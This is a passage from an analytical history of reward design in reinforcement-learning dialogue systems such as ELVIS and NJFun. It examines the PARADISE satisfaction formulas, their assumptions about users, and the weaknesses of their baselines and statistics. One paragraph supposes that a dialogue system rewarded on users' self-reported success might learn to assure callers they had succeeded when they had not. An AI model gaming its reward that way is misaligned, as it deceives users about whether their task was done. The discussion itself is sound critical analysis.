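The test callers interrupted almost three times as often as students who apparently had the same strategies, and ELVIS understood them less well. The strategies can't account for differences between people who used the same ones. Read-First starts reading messages that the caller may not want, but it did not make the students interrupt more. The test callers were much closer to the SI interns in number of turns. Walker mentions no tutorial for the test group, which may matter because the students had made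 a tutorial call first and the interns had not.

The students' satisfaction with this pair of strategies averaged 28.9 on Fromer's scale, about 0.7 points above the average for all three pairs. Adding the 1.4 points from dropping MI gives an expected gain, based on the training data, of roughly 2 points. The sum is inexact because Fromer and Walker converted the survey answers slightly differently. It may also be too high, since the best of three similar averages is usually high partly by luck. Six unusually generous callers would be enough to explain the remaining 2 points or so of the observed gain.

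### What the comparison can be credited to

Frampton and Lemon (2009) read the result more generously in their survey, *Recent research advances in Reinforcement Learning in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, concluding that a more data-driven definition of reward led to a better strategy than a random one. They describe the reward as the callers' actual satisfaction scores, but Walker used the scores that the performance function predicted. They also criticise the evaluation of another AT&T system, NJFun, because its baseline was random choice rather than a good hand-written strategy, an objection that applies equally to ELVIS.

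The test also can't show that the reward was good, because Walker did not compare it with any other. Simpler rewards would probably have led to the same version of ELVIS. SI callers were more satisfied than MI callers, and students were most satisfied with Read-First and Summarize-System, so a designer who just compared average ratings would have chosen those three strategies.

Rewarding only completed tasks would probably have produced the same policy, despite Walker's argument that such a reward could not distinguish between the strategies. Callers could finish the tasks with any strategy, but did so more often with some than with others. They reported success in 87 per cent of SI training calls and 80 per cent of MI ones. Among the students, the proportion was highest for Read-First with Summarize-System. These differences may be due to chance, but the algorithm picks the highest average,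 so it would have acted on them anyway.

Walker conceded that a conventional experiment might have been possible at such a small scale. It would have treated each choice of strategy as a factor and compared the results with standard statistical tests, and it could have been more informative. With 219 calls and every combination used equally often, about 110 calls would have used each type of initiative and 73 each reading strategy. Random assignment would also have separated the effect of the reading strategy from that of the summaries.

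To test whether the method was feasible, Walker had to work out how to represent the states and strategies of a real system. She expected the method to be useful for harder problems, such as changing the initiative during a call or choosing among ways to recover from errors. Conventional experiments become impractical for these problems because each new choice multiplies the number of policies. Reinforcement learning has to estimate only one utility for each strategy in each state, which for ELVIS under SI means 18 utilities instead of 729 policies. This reduction depends on the states recording everything about the earlier call that affects how it will end, and Walker listed choosing what to record as one of the unsolved problems.

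## What the method assumed about users

Very little of the gain in Walker's test came through the measures that ELVIS had learned to improve. One possible reason is that the method took a good deal for granted about callers:

| Step in the method | What it assumes about callers |
|---|---|
| Add up the survey answers | The total measures how satisfied a caller was |
| Fit one regression to everyone's calls | One linear formula describes every caller |
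| Use Comp as the measure of success | A caller who thinks she succeeded can count as having succeeded |
| Use the fitted weights as a reward | If ELVIS changes a measure, satisfaction changes by the fitted weight |
| Pass the final score back through the call | A rating given after the call reflects choices made early in it |
| Estimate what happens next from the logs | Future callers will react as past callers did |
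| Keep the formula fixed | Callers want the same things after practice |

Walker and Fromer discussed some of these themselves, and later researchers challenged others.

### Adding up the survey

Walker and colleagues had good precedent for relying on ratings when they proposed PARADISE, because other researchers often used satisfaction as an external indicator of a dialogue system's usability. Walker wanted several questions about different aspects of the call, rather than one, so that callers would concentrate on rating the system. Adding up the answers also makes the score depend less on how a caller interprets any one question.

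Adding up the survey answers only makes sense if they all measure the same thing. Hone and Graham objected in 2000 that the PARADISE survey was based on neither theory nor well-conducted empirical research, and that the total would be meaningless without evidence of a common factor. Hajdinjak and Mihelič repeated the objection in *The PARADISE Evaluation Framework* (2006) and added their own data.

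Some of the questions ELVIS's callers answered had little to do with its strategies. They rated the clarity of the synthetic voice, which no strategy could change, and the slowness of the replies, which depended largely on the email software. Those answers made the total a noisier measure of the strategies' effects.

The scoring also gave some questions more influence than others because they had more options on the form. On Fromer's scale, the answer about pace could change the total by four points, but the answer about whether the caller would use ELVIS regularly could change it by only two. Walker later removed this imbalance by converting every answer to a scale from 1 to 5.

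Hajdinjak and Mihelič used eight of the nine ELVIS questions to evaluate a telephone weather service. In both of their experiments a hidden person did the speech understanding, so recognition errors almost disappeared. In the first, with 76 users, this person also decided what the system would say. In the second, with 68 users, a newly built dialogue manager decided. Hajdinjak and Mihelič fitted one formula to the total of all eight answers and another to four answers that they thought reflected the management of the dialogue:

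| Who managed the dialogue | Answers in the total | Measures and their weights | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | All eight | "No data" replies −0.69; replies pointing to available data −0.16 | 0.58 |
| Person | Four | "No data" replies −0.61; replies pointing to available data −0.16; Comp 0.21 | 0.59 |
| Program | All eight | Share of checking questions −0.30; time per task −0.23; kappa 0.18 | 0.26 |
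| Program | Four | Share of checking questions −0.35; kappa 0.35; share of replies giving information 0.35; share of requests abandoned −0.17 | 0.46 |

In the second experiment, the choice of questions greatly affected both the measures and the fit. Hajdinjak and Mihelič chose the four questions partly because the answers were easy to predict, so some of the improvement in fit was inevitable. They recommend adding up only the answers about the part of the system being evaluated. For ELVIS, that would have meant leaving out at least the answers about the voice.

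Hajdinjak and Mihelič also tried to predict each answer separately. In the first experiment, the number of "no data" replies was the best predictor for five questions, including whether the voice was easy to understand. A missing forecast doesn't make a voice less clear, so disappointed users probably marked the system down on every question, though Hajdinjak and Mihelič don't draw this conclusion. That would partly justify adding up the answers, since they may largely reflect one overall impression, but that impression can depend on things outside the system's control, such as whether a forecast exists.

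The callers' reasons for taking part may also have affected their ratings. In her acknowledgements, Fromer thanks the employees, students and friends who tried ELVIS "after I cornered them and pitifully begged for their assistance". People doing her a favour may have rated the system kindly. Equal kindness from everyone would raise all the totals without changing the weights, but if one group of callers was kinder than another, the difference could look like an effect of the system.

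### One formula for every caller

None of ELVIS's formulas has a term for who is calling. Callers had to share a formula to some extent, because Walker had only three ratings per person, too few to fit four weights to each caller separately, and a new caller has no ratings.

An average can hide strong preferences. Suppose half of all callers care only about being understood and the other half care only about speed, and each group's ratings change by 0.6 standard deviations for every standard deviation of change in what it cares about. A regression on everyone's calls will give both measures a weight of about 0.3. A strategy that improves recognition by one standard deviation and slows calls down by the same amount then earns the same reward as before, although half the callers would much prefer it and half would dislike it.

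Fromer acknowledged that ELVIS learned only for "the general user" and suggested separate models for novices and experts. According to the *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019), a 2000 follow-up study of PARADISE by Walker and others also found that the framework could not distinguish between groups of users.

A linear formula also can't describe a measure whose best value is in the middle of its range. SI callers were most satisfied when they selected messages by sender or subject exactly twice, and neither a positive nor a negative weight on the number of selections would capture that.

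The regressions also treated the ratings as independent, even though each caller gave several. When Walker and colleagues compared system initiative with mixed initiative directly, they had instead treated the 36 interns as the independent cases.

One remedy is to subtract each caller's own averages from her ratings and measurements before fitting the formula. The weights then describe how her ratings change from one call to the next, which is closer to what a reward needs. The test statistics published with the three later ELVIS formulas rule out the possibility that this adjustment was made. It would have suited the students' calls well, because each student tried several versions of ELVIS, but it would not have helped with comparing SI and MI, since each intern used only one of them.

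### Success as the caller saw it

Walker measured success by the callers' own reports (Comp) rather than kappa, because earlier results had suggested that these predicted satisfaction better. This is sensible if the only aim is to predict ratings, but a caller who has written down the wrong meeting room doesn't know it when she fills in the survey, so she may report success.

Comp, the user's own report of whether the task was completed, makes less sense as a reward, because ELVIS would earn as much from a caller who wrongly believed they had the right room as from one who did have it. Walker had rejected satisfaction as a reward on its own because it could be high even if the system didn't help people complete their task, and Comp has the same weakness. She says the performance function combines subjective preferences with objective measures of performance, but when it uses Comp, the success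 term is subjective too.

Some of Comp's advantage as a predictor may come from the survey itself. Callers answered the completion question on the same web page as the satisfaction questions, and Walker and colleagues list the completion question first. Someone in a good mood may be more likely both to say yes to it and to give high satisfaction ratings. Walker doesn't consider this possibility.

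The two measures also rank the strategies differently. More SI callers than MI callers reported success, but kappa was slightly higher with MI. Among the students, the version with Read-First had the most reported successes, and the version with Read-Choice-Prompt had the highest kappa. In Walker's formula, the gap in reported success between those two versions (0.89 against 0.84) gives Read-First an advantage of about 0.04. Using kappa instead would have put Read-First at a small disadvantage, but would hardly have affected SI's lead over MI, which came from better recognition. Given the mistake in the answer key, it isn't clear that kappa's ranking is right either.

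ELVIS's designers had written all its prompts in advance, so it could not learn to convince callers that they had succeeded when they had not. A system that chose its own wording might learn to do this by assuring callers that they had found what they needed.

Walker defended her reward mainly by arguing that task completion alone could not have distinguished between strategies when nearly all users succeed with each of them. The algorithm could still have chosen a strategy based on the small differences in completion rates, but those differences would not have made the choice reliable.

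An experimenter would need about 440 calls with each strategy to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting, at the usual .05 level, a true difference in completion as small as the one between the SI and MI training calls (87 against 80 per cent). The average performance scores of the interns' SI and MI calls differed by 0.42, with a standard deviation of about 0.62, so about 35 calls with each would be enough to detect that difference. Both estimates treat the calls as independent, and the second is biased in the performance function's favour because the team had fitted the function to the same calls. With few callers available, the function gave the algorithm a much clearer signal than completion could, but whether it was the right signal depends on the function's weights.

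### What a weight can predict

A regression weight describes differences between past calls. Using it in a reward makes the stronger assumption that if ELVIS does something that improves recognition, the caller will become more satisfied as a result, and by about the amount the weight implies. Walker's 2000 paper does not include this assumption among the seven open issues it lists at the end.

Callers didn't choose which version of ELVIS they used, so the differences in speech recognition and call length between system-initiative and mixed-initiative calls were probably caused by the strategy. Only the inference from those measures to user satisfaction relies on correlation.

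That step goes wrong if something else affects both the measure and the rating, as when misheard names annoyed the interns and also made them ask for more summaries. It also goes wrong if a strategy pleases callers in a way the measures don't record. Comparing each strategy's ratings directly would have avoided both problems, but it would have required a survey after every call.

Hajdinjak and Mihelič advise removing one of any pair of measures with a correlation above 0.7, because small errors in the data can have a large effect on the weights of strongly correlated measures. In their second experiment, time per task had a correlation of 0.8 with the system's response time, and only time per task is in the formula. Leaving out response time is fine for predicting ratings but risky when the formula is used as a reward. If the wait for each reply was what bothered users, a system rewarded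 for short tasks might drop useful questions without shortening the waits.

Their results also suggest that a weight can depend as much on the system as on its users. The formulas from the first experiment have no measure in common with those from the second. Users who often heard that there was no data gave much lower ratings when a person managed the dialogue, but the number of these replies made no significant difference when the program did. Hajdinjak and Mihelič credit the new dialogue manager, which steered users towards information that the system did have. If they are right, users still wanted forecasts but were less annoyed when they couldn't get one. Using the first formula as a reward for the second system would have penalised it heavily for replies that users no longer minded much.

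Chance may explain some of the change, because a regression with many measures and few users can easily pick out different measures each time. Hajdinjak and Mihelič started with 25 possible measures and fewer than 80 users in each experiment. They also removed about a tenth of the data as outliers, which raised R-squared for the full survey from 0.44 to 0.58 in the first experiment and from 0.18 to 0.26 in the second.

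The ELVIS formulas agree with one another much better, at least about recognition. Hajdinjak and Mihelič see a problem with this kind of agreement, because they think recognition errors matter so much to users that the errors hide the effects of other measures. They also think users can reliably judge how a system manages a conversation only when there are no such errors. If so, the small weights on everything except recognition are a poor guide to what ELVIS's callers would have wanted from a system that understood them well.

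### One rating for a whole call

Callers rated ELVIS after they had hung up, and the learning calculation credited the resulting score to choices that ELVIS had made minutes earlier. Over enough calls, the effects of chance events later in the conversation should average out. ELVIS also kept the same strategies throughout each call, which helped.

Every call contained two tasks. Susan needed the details of the meeting from Kim's message and a phone number from Lee's. A caller might find Kim's message easily and then spend three minutes trying to get ELVIS to recognise "Lee". She would give one rating for both tasks, and a low score would count equally against everything ELVIS had done.

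Walker put two tasks in each call to give the conversations some internal structure. The team could have asked for a rating after each task, although stopping for a survey might have changed how the second task went.

Walker thought that ELVIS might have learned the best policy from fewer calls if it had also received rewards during each call. Fromer had tried this, but she derived her local rewards from ratings of whole calls, so they could not show which moments callers had liked. Researchers later began to model satisfaction at each exchange. The *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* describes one model in which a user's current judgement depends on what has just happened and on earlier judgements. If people form opinions this way, a bad start can affect their judgements for the rest of the call, and a single rating at the end can't show how much the early choices contributed.

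### Callers who learn

ELVIS's estimates of what callers would do next came from logs of real calls, which Walker considered more realistic than a model assumed in advance. The estimates should hold for people who resemble the callers in the logs and have had about as much practice.

Callers had little practice with the system. Each person made three experimental calls, so a typical call in the logs was the caller's second. ELVIS understood the interns using its mixed-initiative version better with each call, so an estimate that pools all three calls is too pessimistic for someone making her third. It would be even less accurate for people who phoned every day. Fromer observed that callers who know what they can say tend to avoid timeouts, help messages and rejections, so practice would also change the paths that calls take.

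Walker pointed out that all her experiments were short-term and used novices, whereas people would use an email system many times. She expected that callers' preferences might change as they became more expert, and that the performance function might have to change too. Fromer thought that experienced callers might be more satisfied with MI because it gave them more control.

The interns' third calls give an idea of how large a change would matter. SI still had a recognition score 0.16 higher than MI, which was worth at least 0.39 in the 1998 performance function. But the MI calls were 85 seconds shorter. Walker and colleagues' test of the difference in length implies that elapsed time had a standard deviation of at least 59 seconds, so MI's advantage was at most 85 / 59 = 1.44 standard deviations. If callers completed the task equally often with both strategies, MI would score higher only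 if the weight on elapsed time were at least

$$\frac{0.39}{1.44} \approx 0.27$$

instead of the fitted 0.15. Callers would have to mind lost time roughly twice as much as the novices did, or more. That is a big change but hardly an outlandish one for someone who checks her email by phone every morning. ELVIS could not have detected it, because the formula had replaced the surveys in which callers would have said so.

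### Small mailboxes, set tasks and interruptions

Walker also warned that parts of the learned policy might be sensitive to the tasks used in the experiment. Every caller made the same three set calls, each of which required finding specific information in two messages. People checking their own email may only want to know whether anything urgent has arrived, and might well prefer a different kind of summary.

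The inboxes were also small, with about half a dozen messages each. Walker noted that the best strategies might be different for a folder with hundreds. For example, all three reading strategies begin by listing the subjects of the matching messages. If each subject took three seconds to read out, Read-First would spend ten minutes listing 200 messages before reading the first one.

Read-First also depended on barge-in, the callers' ability to interrupt, and Walker noted that ELVIS might have learned a different strategy without it. Her six test callers seem to have made good use of it. But her performance function gave barge-ins a negative weight, so the reward slightly penalised ELVIS whenever callers interrupted, even though interrupting made Read-First tolerable.

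## 1999 to 2002: NJFun is rewarded for task completion instead

A system whose reward doesn't come from a fitted formula can avoid many of these assumptions about callers. Walker and Litman tried this with two AT&T colleagues, Satinder Singh and Michael Kearns. They first reanalysed old calls, using survey answers as rewards. Then they built NJFun, a telephone guide to activities in New Jersey, and rewarded it only for getting the caller's request exactly right. After learning, NJFun got more requests right, but callers rated it about the same.

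### Old calls with new rewards

In *Reinforcement Learning for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (1999), Singh, Kearns and colleagues reanalysed 227 dialogues from ELVIS and 146 from TOOT, a telephone guide to train times. They wrote a program that let them choose the state variables and the reward, then estimated probabilities from the logs and ran value iteration, as the ELVIS team had done. The reward was the user satisfaction score for ELVIS and, for TOOT, the answer to a survey question about whether the caller would use the system again (1 for "yes", 0 for "maybe" and −1 for "no").

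In the first TOOT analysis, the states recorded which of five items the system had (the two cities, the date, the hour, and a.m. or p.m.) and whether the caller had confirmed them all. The learned policy asked for missing items, read everything back for confirmation and then gave the train information. The algorithm found this sensible policy without any description of the task.

But the choice of states had ruled out confirming items one at a time. TOOT could do this, but the states didn't record whether the caller had said yes. Confirming a city therefore left the call in the same state, and a policy that chose to do so would repeat the question forever. When Singh and colleagues used states that counted confirmed items, the value of a state rose steadily with that count and hardly depended on how many items TOOT had recorded without confirmation. Confirming single items may have been worthwhile,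 but the algorithm couldn't have learned this using the first set of states.

Call length also mattered differently in the two systems. Longer TOOT calls had lower values, whereas ELVIS had a best length for each level of progress through the task, with lower values on either side. This is another pattern that a linear formula can't describe. (These values are expected ratings from a given point in the call, so they don't directly show how long callers wanted their calls to be.)

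The researchers then repeated the TOOT analyses of confirmation, length and signs of trouble, using callers' own reports of whether they had completed the task as the reward. The results were basically the same, except that length was less strongly related to value. This is limited evidence that the choice of reward doesn't matter, because both rewards came from the same people's answers about the same calls. The researchers also didn't repeat their comparison of initiative, in which system initiative had done better for both TOOT and ELVIS. They didn't test any of these policies on new callers.

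### What NJFun could choose

*Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Litman and colleagues, 2011; first published in 2002) gives the fullest account of NJFun. A caller who wanted to go winetasting in Lambertville in the morning had to convey three items: the activity, the place and the time of day. NJFun asked for each item at most twice. If it still had no value for an item, it searched its database without that item.

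One of its choices was how to ask. These are the options for the place:

| Initiative | What NJFun says | What the recogniser accepts |
|---|---|---|
| System | Asks for the name of the town | The town only |
| Mixed | Asks for the town and adds that the caller can also give the time | The town and the time |
| User | Asks for "more information" | The town and the time |

NJFun's "user initiative" is closest to what the ELVIS team called "mixed initiative". NJFun's "mixed initiative" is close to the combination that the ELVIS experiments had left out, in which the prompt tells callers what to say but the recogniser accepts more than one item. NJFun used mixed initiative only when asking for something a second time.

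The other choice was whether to check an item with a yes-or-no question, such as "Did you say you are interested in Lambertville?", or to move on.

The state had seven variables: whether NJFun had greeted the caller, which item it was working on, whether it had a value for that item, how confident the recogniser was (or whether the caller had confirmed the value), how often NJFun had asked, which grammar it had used, and whether there had been trouble earlier in the call. Only 62 combinations could occur. NJFun had two options in 42 of them, so there were 2⁴², or about 4.4 trillion, possible policies. As with ELVIS, some of these would sound identical to callers.

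The training callers were 54 AT&T employees who were not involved in the project. Each had six tasks, and together they completed 311 dialogues. Whenever NJFun had a choice, it picked one of the two options at random. Because it chose at each decision point, rather than keeping its strategies for the whole call as ELVIS had, the team could separate the effect of the greeting from that of later confirmations. The random choices also produced balanced data, with 155 calls opening with system initiative and 156 with user initiative.

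### A reward for exact completion

The team called its reward Binary Completion. It was 1 if NJFun searched the database with exactly the activity, place and time in the caller's task description, and −1 otherwise. *Automatic Optimization of Dialogue Management* (Litman, Kearns and colleagues, 2000) describes the same measure with 0 in place of −1, which doesn't change the best policy.

None of the papers on NJFun explains why the team chose task completion over a fitted satisfaction function. Singh, Kearns and colleagues (2000), in *Empirical Evaluation of a Reinforcement Learning Spoken Dialogue System*, come closest. They assume that the designer has picked a reward that is fairly easy to measure, list satisfaction, task completion and sales figures as candidates, and then "commit to" completion. In her 2000 paper on ELVIS, Walker had said that the New Jersey experiments would explore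 several reward functions. The team did work out the best policy for a more lenient measure of completion, which was nearly the same as the one for Binary Completion, but they tested only the Binary Completion policy on new callers. Both the 2002 article and Litman and colleagues leave a learned reward like the one for ELVIS to future work.

The team probably chose task completion as NJFun's reward largely for convenience. But satisfaction was also convenient to measure, because NJFun ended each call by asking the caller to say "good", "so-so" or "bad". The team used these ratings to evaluate NJFun, not to train it.

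The learned policy opened with "How may I help you?" If NJFun didn't get an activity from the reply, it asked for one using system initiative. When it had to ask again for the place, it generally used mixed initiative. It mostly confirmed items when the recogniser's confidence was low, with different cut-offs for different items.

ELVIS had learned to use system initiative. The difference in reward could have contributed to the different result, but so could the systems' different recognisers and tasks. If open questions led to more recognition errors, those errors would lower a reward based on mean recognition score even if NJFun corrected them later, but they would not affect Binary Completion.

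### More completed tasks, the same ratings

Another 21 employees did the same six tasks with the learned policy, completing 124 dialogues. The table combines the results in the 2002 article with the total satisfaction score from Litman and colleagues:

| Measure (range) | Training | Test | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary Completion | 52% | 64% | .059 |
| Weak completion (−1 to 3) | 1.72 | 2.18 | .029 |
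| Recognition of the three items (0 to 3) | 2.48 | 2.67 | .038 |
| Good, so-so or bad (1 to −1) | 0.18 | 0.11 | .42 |
| Easy to find a place (1 to 5) | 3.38 | 3.39 | .98 |
| Knew what to say (1 to 5) | 3.71 | 3.64 | .71 |
| NJFun understood (1 to 5) | 3.42 | 3.52 | .58 |
| Would use regularly (1 to 5) | 2.87 | 2.72 | .55 |
| Total of the last four answers (4 to 20) | 13.38 | 13.29 | .86 |

Weak completion gives a point for each correct item if none is wrong, so a search for anything in New Jersey in the morning would score 1 for the winetasting task. This measure improved significantly even though it was not the reward. The improvement in the reward itself just missed significance at the usual .05 level, and its p-value implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from just below zero to about 23 percentage points. Singh and colleagues call a result like this a trend in a footnote, but in their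 conclusion they call the improvement significant.

None of the callers' ratings changed significantly. Judging by the p-value for the total, any true change in it was probably no more than about one point in either direction. Walker's test of ELVIS had found a gain of 4.2 points on a scale twice as wide, equivalent to about 2 points on NJFun's scale, so the NJFun test would probably have detected a gain that large.

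Walker's ELVIS formula would predict only a small gain in satisfaction from better task completion, and a gain that small could easily have gone undetected. The rise in completion from 52 to 64 per cent is a little under a quarter of a standard deviation. The formula gives completion a weight of 0.27, so satisfaction would rise by only about 0.06 standard deviations. The flat ratings therefore don't show that callers were indifferent to success. The survey also asked callers whether they had completed the task, but the published results leave out the answers, so it isn't clear that callers noticed the improvement.

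The ratings did become less extreme, with fewer test callers than training callers giving very good or very bad ones. Singh and colleagues had no firm explanation. Perhaps random choices had produced some unusually smooth calls and some unusually irritating ones, while a fixed policy made calls more alike.

The gain in completion was also uneven. On the first two tasks, completion fell from 66 to 55 per cent, though the drop was not significant. On the last four it rose from 46 to 69 per cent (p < .001). The team suggests that the policy suits experienced callers, because most of the training calls came from people who had already done two tasks. But everyone did the tasks in the same order, so the later tasks may have suited the policy better. In training, callers did worse on the later tasks than on the first two, which is hard to explain if practice was the main difference.

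### Whether a designer could have done as well

The test compared learned choices with random ones, and the team recognised that a good hand-written policy would have been a more standard baseline. They could not agree on what the best one was. But they could use the random training calls to estimate how several common policies would have done, by picking out the calls in which NJFun happened to make every choice that a given policy would have made. Here the published average rewards are converted into completed calls and percentages:

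| Policy | Matching training calls | Completed | Completion predicted by the learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 12 | 10 | 77% |
| User initiative, always confirm | 11 | 7 | 66% |
| User initiative, never confirm | 15 | 6 | 53% |
| System initiative, always confirm | 5 | 1 | 50% |
| System initiative, never confirm | 11 | 5 | 54% |
| Varied initiative | 13 | 6 | 53% |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the learned policy outperformed several standard ones. Its lead over user initiative with constant confirmation was not significant (p = .30), and the comparison is biased towards the learned policy, because the algorithm had chosen it using these same calls and some options look best in training partly by luck. When new callers tried the learned policy, they completed 64 per cent of their tasks rather than 77, so the gain was less than half of what the model had predicted.

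The 11 training calls that used user initiative and confirmed everything also had a 64 per cent completion rate. Eleven calls give a very rough estimate, but a designer might have matched the learned policy with that simple rule. The estimates therefore only partly address Frampton and Lemon's complaint about the random baseline.

### Completion or fitted satisfaction

A program could calculate NJFun's reward from the logs, without the hand labelling that ELVIS's fitted reward needed. But it also needed a record of each caller's task, which would not have existed outside an experiment. If someone asked for Lambertville and NJFun searched for Morristown, the log would look like a successful search for Morristown. So neither reward was ready for a system that learns from its everyday calls. The spoken rating at the end of each NJFun call would have been easier to collect in ordinary use, if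 callers stayed on the line to give it.

Walker had defended the fitted reward by arguing that task completion can't separate strategies when callers succeed with all of them. NJFun didn't have this problem, because nearly half of its training calls failed by the strict definition. But if a much better recogniser had let NJFun understand its callers nearly every time, checking all three items and checking none would both have earned close to 1, even though one policy asks three extra questions. The fitted function could still choose between them, but only if it included a measure that the extra questions changed. Walker's 2000 formula has no term for call length, so it might not have done any better.

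Binary Completion also ignores everything that happens before the search. The training calls ranged from 3 to 11 caller utterances, and a success earned the same reward regardless of length. The designers limited the harm by letting NJFun ask for each item only twice and by allowing only choices that would make sense to a caller. A system with more freedom could learn to ask callers too many questions. One advantage of Binary Completion was that NJFun, unlike ELVIS, could not earn a reward from a caller who wrongly believed that she had the right answer.

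NJFun improved on its reward without raising its callers' ratings, while ELVIS's ratings rose even though the measures it was rewarded for hardly improved. Since the systems, tasks and callers all differed, these results don't show which reward was better. To compare the rewards on NJFun alone, the researchers could have used the surveys its training callers had filled in to fit a performance function to the same 311 calls, learned a second policy from it and given each policy to half of the new callers.

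## From 2005: Regression rewards after ELVIS

The ELVIS and NJFun teams each needed a working system before they could collect calls to learn from, and each could collect only a few hundred. James Henderson, Oliver Lemon and Kallirroi Georgila avoided this by learning from calls that other laboratories had already recorded. Verena Rieser and Lemon started with no system and trained one on simulated users. Simulated users can't fill in a survey, so Rieser and Lemon depended on a fitted formula even more than the ELVIS team had. Unlike the ELVIS team, they also fitted the formula again after optimising a policy against it.

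### Flight bookings with surveys attached

The COMMUNICATOR collection contains calls to flight-booking systems from eight laboratories. Henderson, Lemon and Georgila (2005), in *Hybrid Reinforcement/Supervised Learning for Dialogue Policies from COMMUNICATOR data*, used 697 dialogues from four of the systems. Henderson, Lemon and Georgila (2008), in *Hybrid Reinforcement/Supervised Learning of Dialogue Policies from Fixed Data Sets*, used 1,683 dialogues from all eight. Their reward took off a point for each system action and added these points at the end of the call:

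| Item | Most points it could add |
|---|---|
| Task actually completed | 100 |
| Caller thought the task was completed | 100 |
| Task was easy | 36 |
| System was easy to understand | 28 |
| System behaved as expected | 32 |
| Caller would use it in future | 36 |

For this reward, Henderson and colleagues took only the relative weights of the last four items from a PARADISE analysis that Walker and others had published in 2001. They cite no analysis for the 100 points for each kind of completion or for the penalty per action. ELVIS's reward predicted satisfaction from measurements, but the 2001 calls came with completed surveys, so Henderson and colleagues could use the answers themselves.

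They tested their policy on simulated users and scored it on how many items of information it collected and confirmed, and how many turns it took. It scored 10 per cent higher than the average of the eight original systems, but this result doesn't show how real callers would have rated it.

A policy trained on the reward alone did very badly. It almost never chose the same actions as the recorded systems, and its choices led to states missing from the data, where its estimates of future reward were unreliable. Henderson and colleagues therefore added a second model, trained to imitate the recorded systems, which kept the policy close to situations the data covered.

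### A music player without a prototype

*Learning Effective Multimodal Dialogue Strategies from Wizard-of-Oz data* (Rieser and Lemon, 2008) describes a system meant to help drivers find songs in a large database. The system could speak or show a list on a screen. Rieser and Lemon give the fullest account of the project in *Learning and Evaluation of Dialogue Strategies for New Applications* (2011).

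Their data came from a German Wizard-of-Oz study. Six people played the system, and 21 others used it for four tasks each while driving in a simulator. To imitate speech recognition errors, a program deleted words from 40 per cent of what the users said before the hidden operator saw it. The operators could present results however they liked, and they often presented too many. One user asked for the song "Layla" and got a table of 142 versions. The user ignored it, named Eric Clapton instead, and later gave the screen display the lowest possible rating.

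Users said that too much information distracted them from driving, but they also preferred short dialogues. These preferences conflict, because the system has to ask more questions to shorten a list of results. The study contained only 177 turns in which an operator presented results, and the operators' habits differed significantly, so Rieser and Lemon didn't expect to find the best policy in the data. They used the data to build a simulation in which an algorithm could search for it.

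### The formula and how it became a reward

After each task, users gave ratings on a five-point scale. Rieser and Lemon chose to predict Task Ease, the average of two answers, on whether the task was easy to solve and whether the user had no problems finding the information. They used stepwise regression, which adds or drops measures according to whether they improve the prediction, and arrived at

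$$\text{Task Ease} = -20.2 \cdot \text{length} + 11.8 \cdot \text{completion} + 8.7 \cdot \text{multimodal score}$$

Length is the number of turns. The multimodal score is itself a rating, the average of four answers about the combination of speech and screen. R-squared was only 0.144, so the formula's typical error was about 93 per cent as large as the error from always guessing the average, compared with 79 per cent for ELVIS's 1998 formula.

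In the published example dialogues, each system turn subtracts 20.2 points and completing the task adds 118, so completion offsets just under six turns. Rieser and Lemon contrast their reward with one from 2007 that gave 10 points for completion and subtracted 1 per turn, a ratio with no empirical basis.

Their own ratio may be less empirical than it looks. They also print the formula with a constant of 1.58 and weights a hundredth as large. If these smaller weights were in points per turn, the predicted Task Ease of a 14-turn dialogue would fall below the bottom of the scale. The weights therefore look standardised, meant for Z-scores, but the example dialogues multiply them by the raw number of turns. Doing so would change how much a turn counts relative to a completed task.

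Simulated users don't give ratings, so Rieser and Lemon replaced the multimodal score with curves that predict it from the number of songs presented. For lists on the screen, the curve rises to a peak at 14.8 songs and then falls more and more steeply. For spoken lists, it falls in a straight line with every extra song. The two curves cross at three songs, so the system should read out very short lists and display longer ones.

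Outside the typical range of list lengths, the screen curve produces scores that no user could have given. The example dialogues show values of 6.57 for 10 songs and 7.23 for 14. A parabola through those points with its peak at 14.8 falls to about −80 at 70 songs, although the users' answers ranged from 1 to 5. With a weight of 8.7, displaying 70 songs would subtract roughly 700 points, about six times what a completed task adds. Penalizing long lists is reasonable because they did annoy drivers, but the size of the penalty comes from the shape of the curve.

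### Training on simulated users

The simulated user's target was a song drawn at random from a database of 438. At each turn the user could add information, repeat something, answer yes or no, change the subject, or say something the system didn't recognise. The simplest way to build such a user is to count how often real users took each action after each kind of system turn. But a quarter of the possible combinations of system turn and user action never occurred in the study, so a simulated user built this way would never produce them.

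Rieser and Lemon dealt with the gaps in two ways. For training, they grouped similar system turns and pooled the users' responses to each group, which gave more varied behaviour. For testing, they kept the separate counts and added one to each, so that no response had a probability of zero. They compared both versions with the study data using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is 0 when they match. They scored 0.095 and 0.087, against 0.43 for a user who responds at random. This shows that both versions resembled the 21 people whose data had gone into them, but not that they would resemble anyone else.

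The simulation also included misunderstandings. Any item the user had not confirmed had a 30 per cent chance of being wrong, and the reward for completion was reduced accordingly.

The state recorded whether the system had each of four items (genre, artist, album and title), whether the user had confirmed each one, and how many songs matched. This gives 2⁸ × 438 = 112,128 combinations, compared with ELVIS's 18 states. The system could ask for an item, check one with a direct question, check one while asking for the next, or present what it had found. If it presented, it then chose between speech and the screen. The learning algorithm adjusted its utilities after each step. Fromer had rejected this approach for ELVIS because it needs too many calls, but here the algorithm had about 20,000 simulated dialogues.

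The resulting policy asks questions to narrow the search until the list is short enough to present. In one test dialogue, a user asks for blues, which matches 175 songs, so the system asks for the artist. The user names the album *Desire* instead, which leaves ten songs, and the system displays them. When another user asks for "Polly", only two versions match, and the system reads out the names of their albums.

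### The test with real users

For comparison, Rieser and Lemon built a policy that imitated the average operator. Using supervised learning, they found a clear rule that operators presented songs by speech when there were up to three matches and on the screen when there were four or more. They found no pattern in when operators chose to present songs. The imitation policy therefore presented its results 48 per cent of the time, the overall frequency in the study, and otherwise followed hand-written rules.

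This made it a weak baseline. It had no upper limit on the length of a list, and its timing was partly random, which was probably not true of any of the operators. A designer who had read the users' complaints could have added a limit of 15 songs in a few minutes. The learned policy did better than an average of the operators' habits, but the test doesn't show that a fitted reward was needed to improve on those habits.

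Seventeen people did six tasks with each policy, in English, while counting objects in a driving simulation. They typed their requests, so that recognition errors would not affect the ratings. These are the averages for the 204 dialogues, beside those from simulation:

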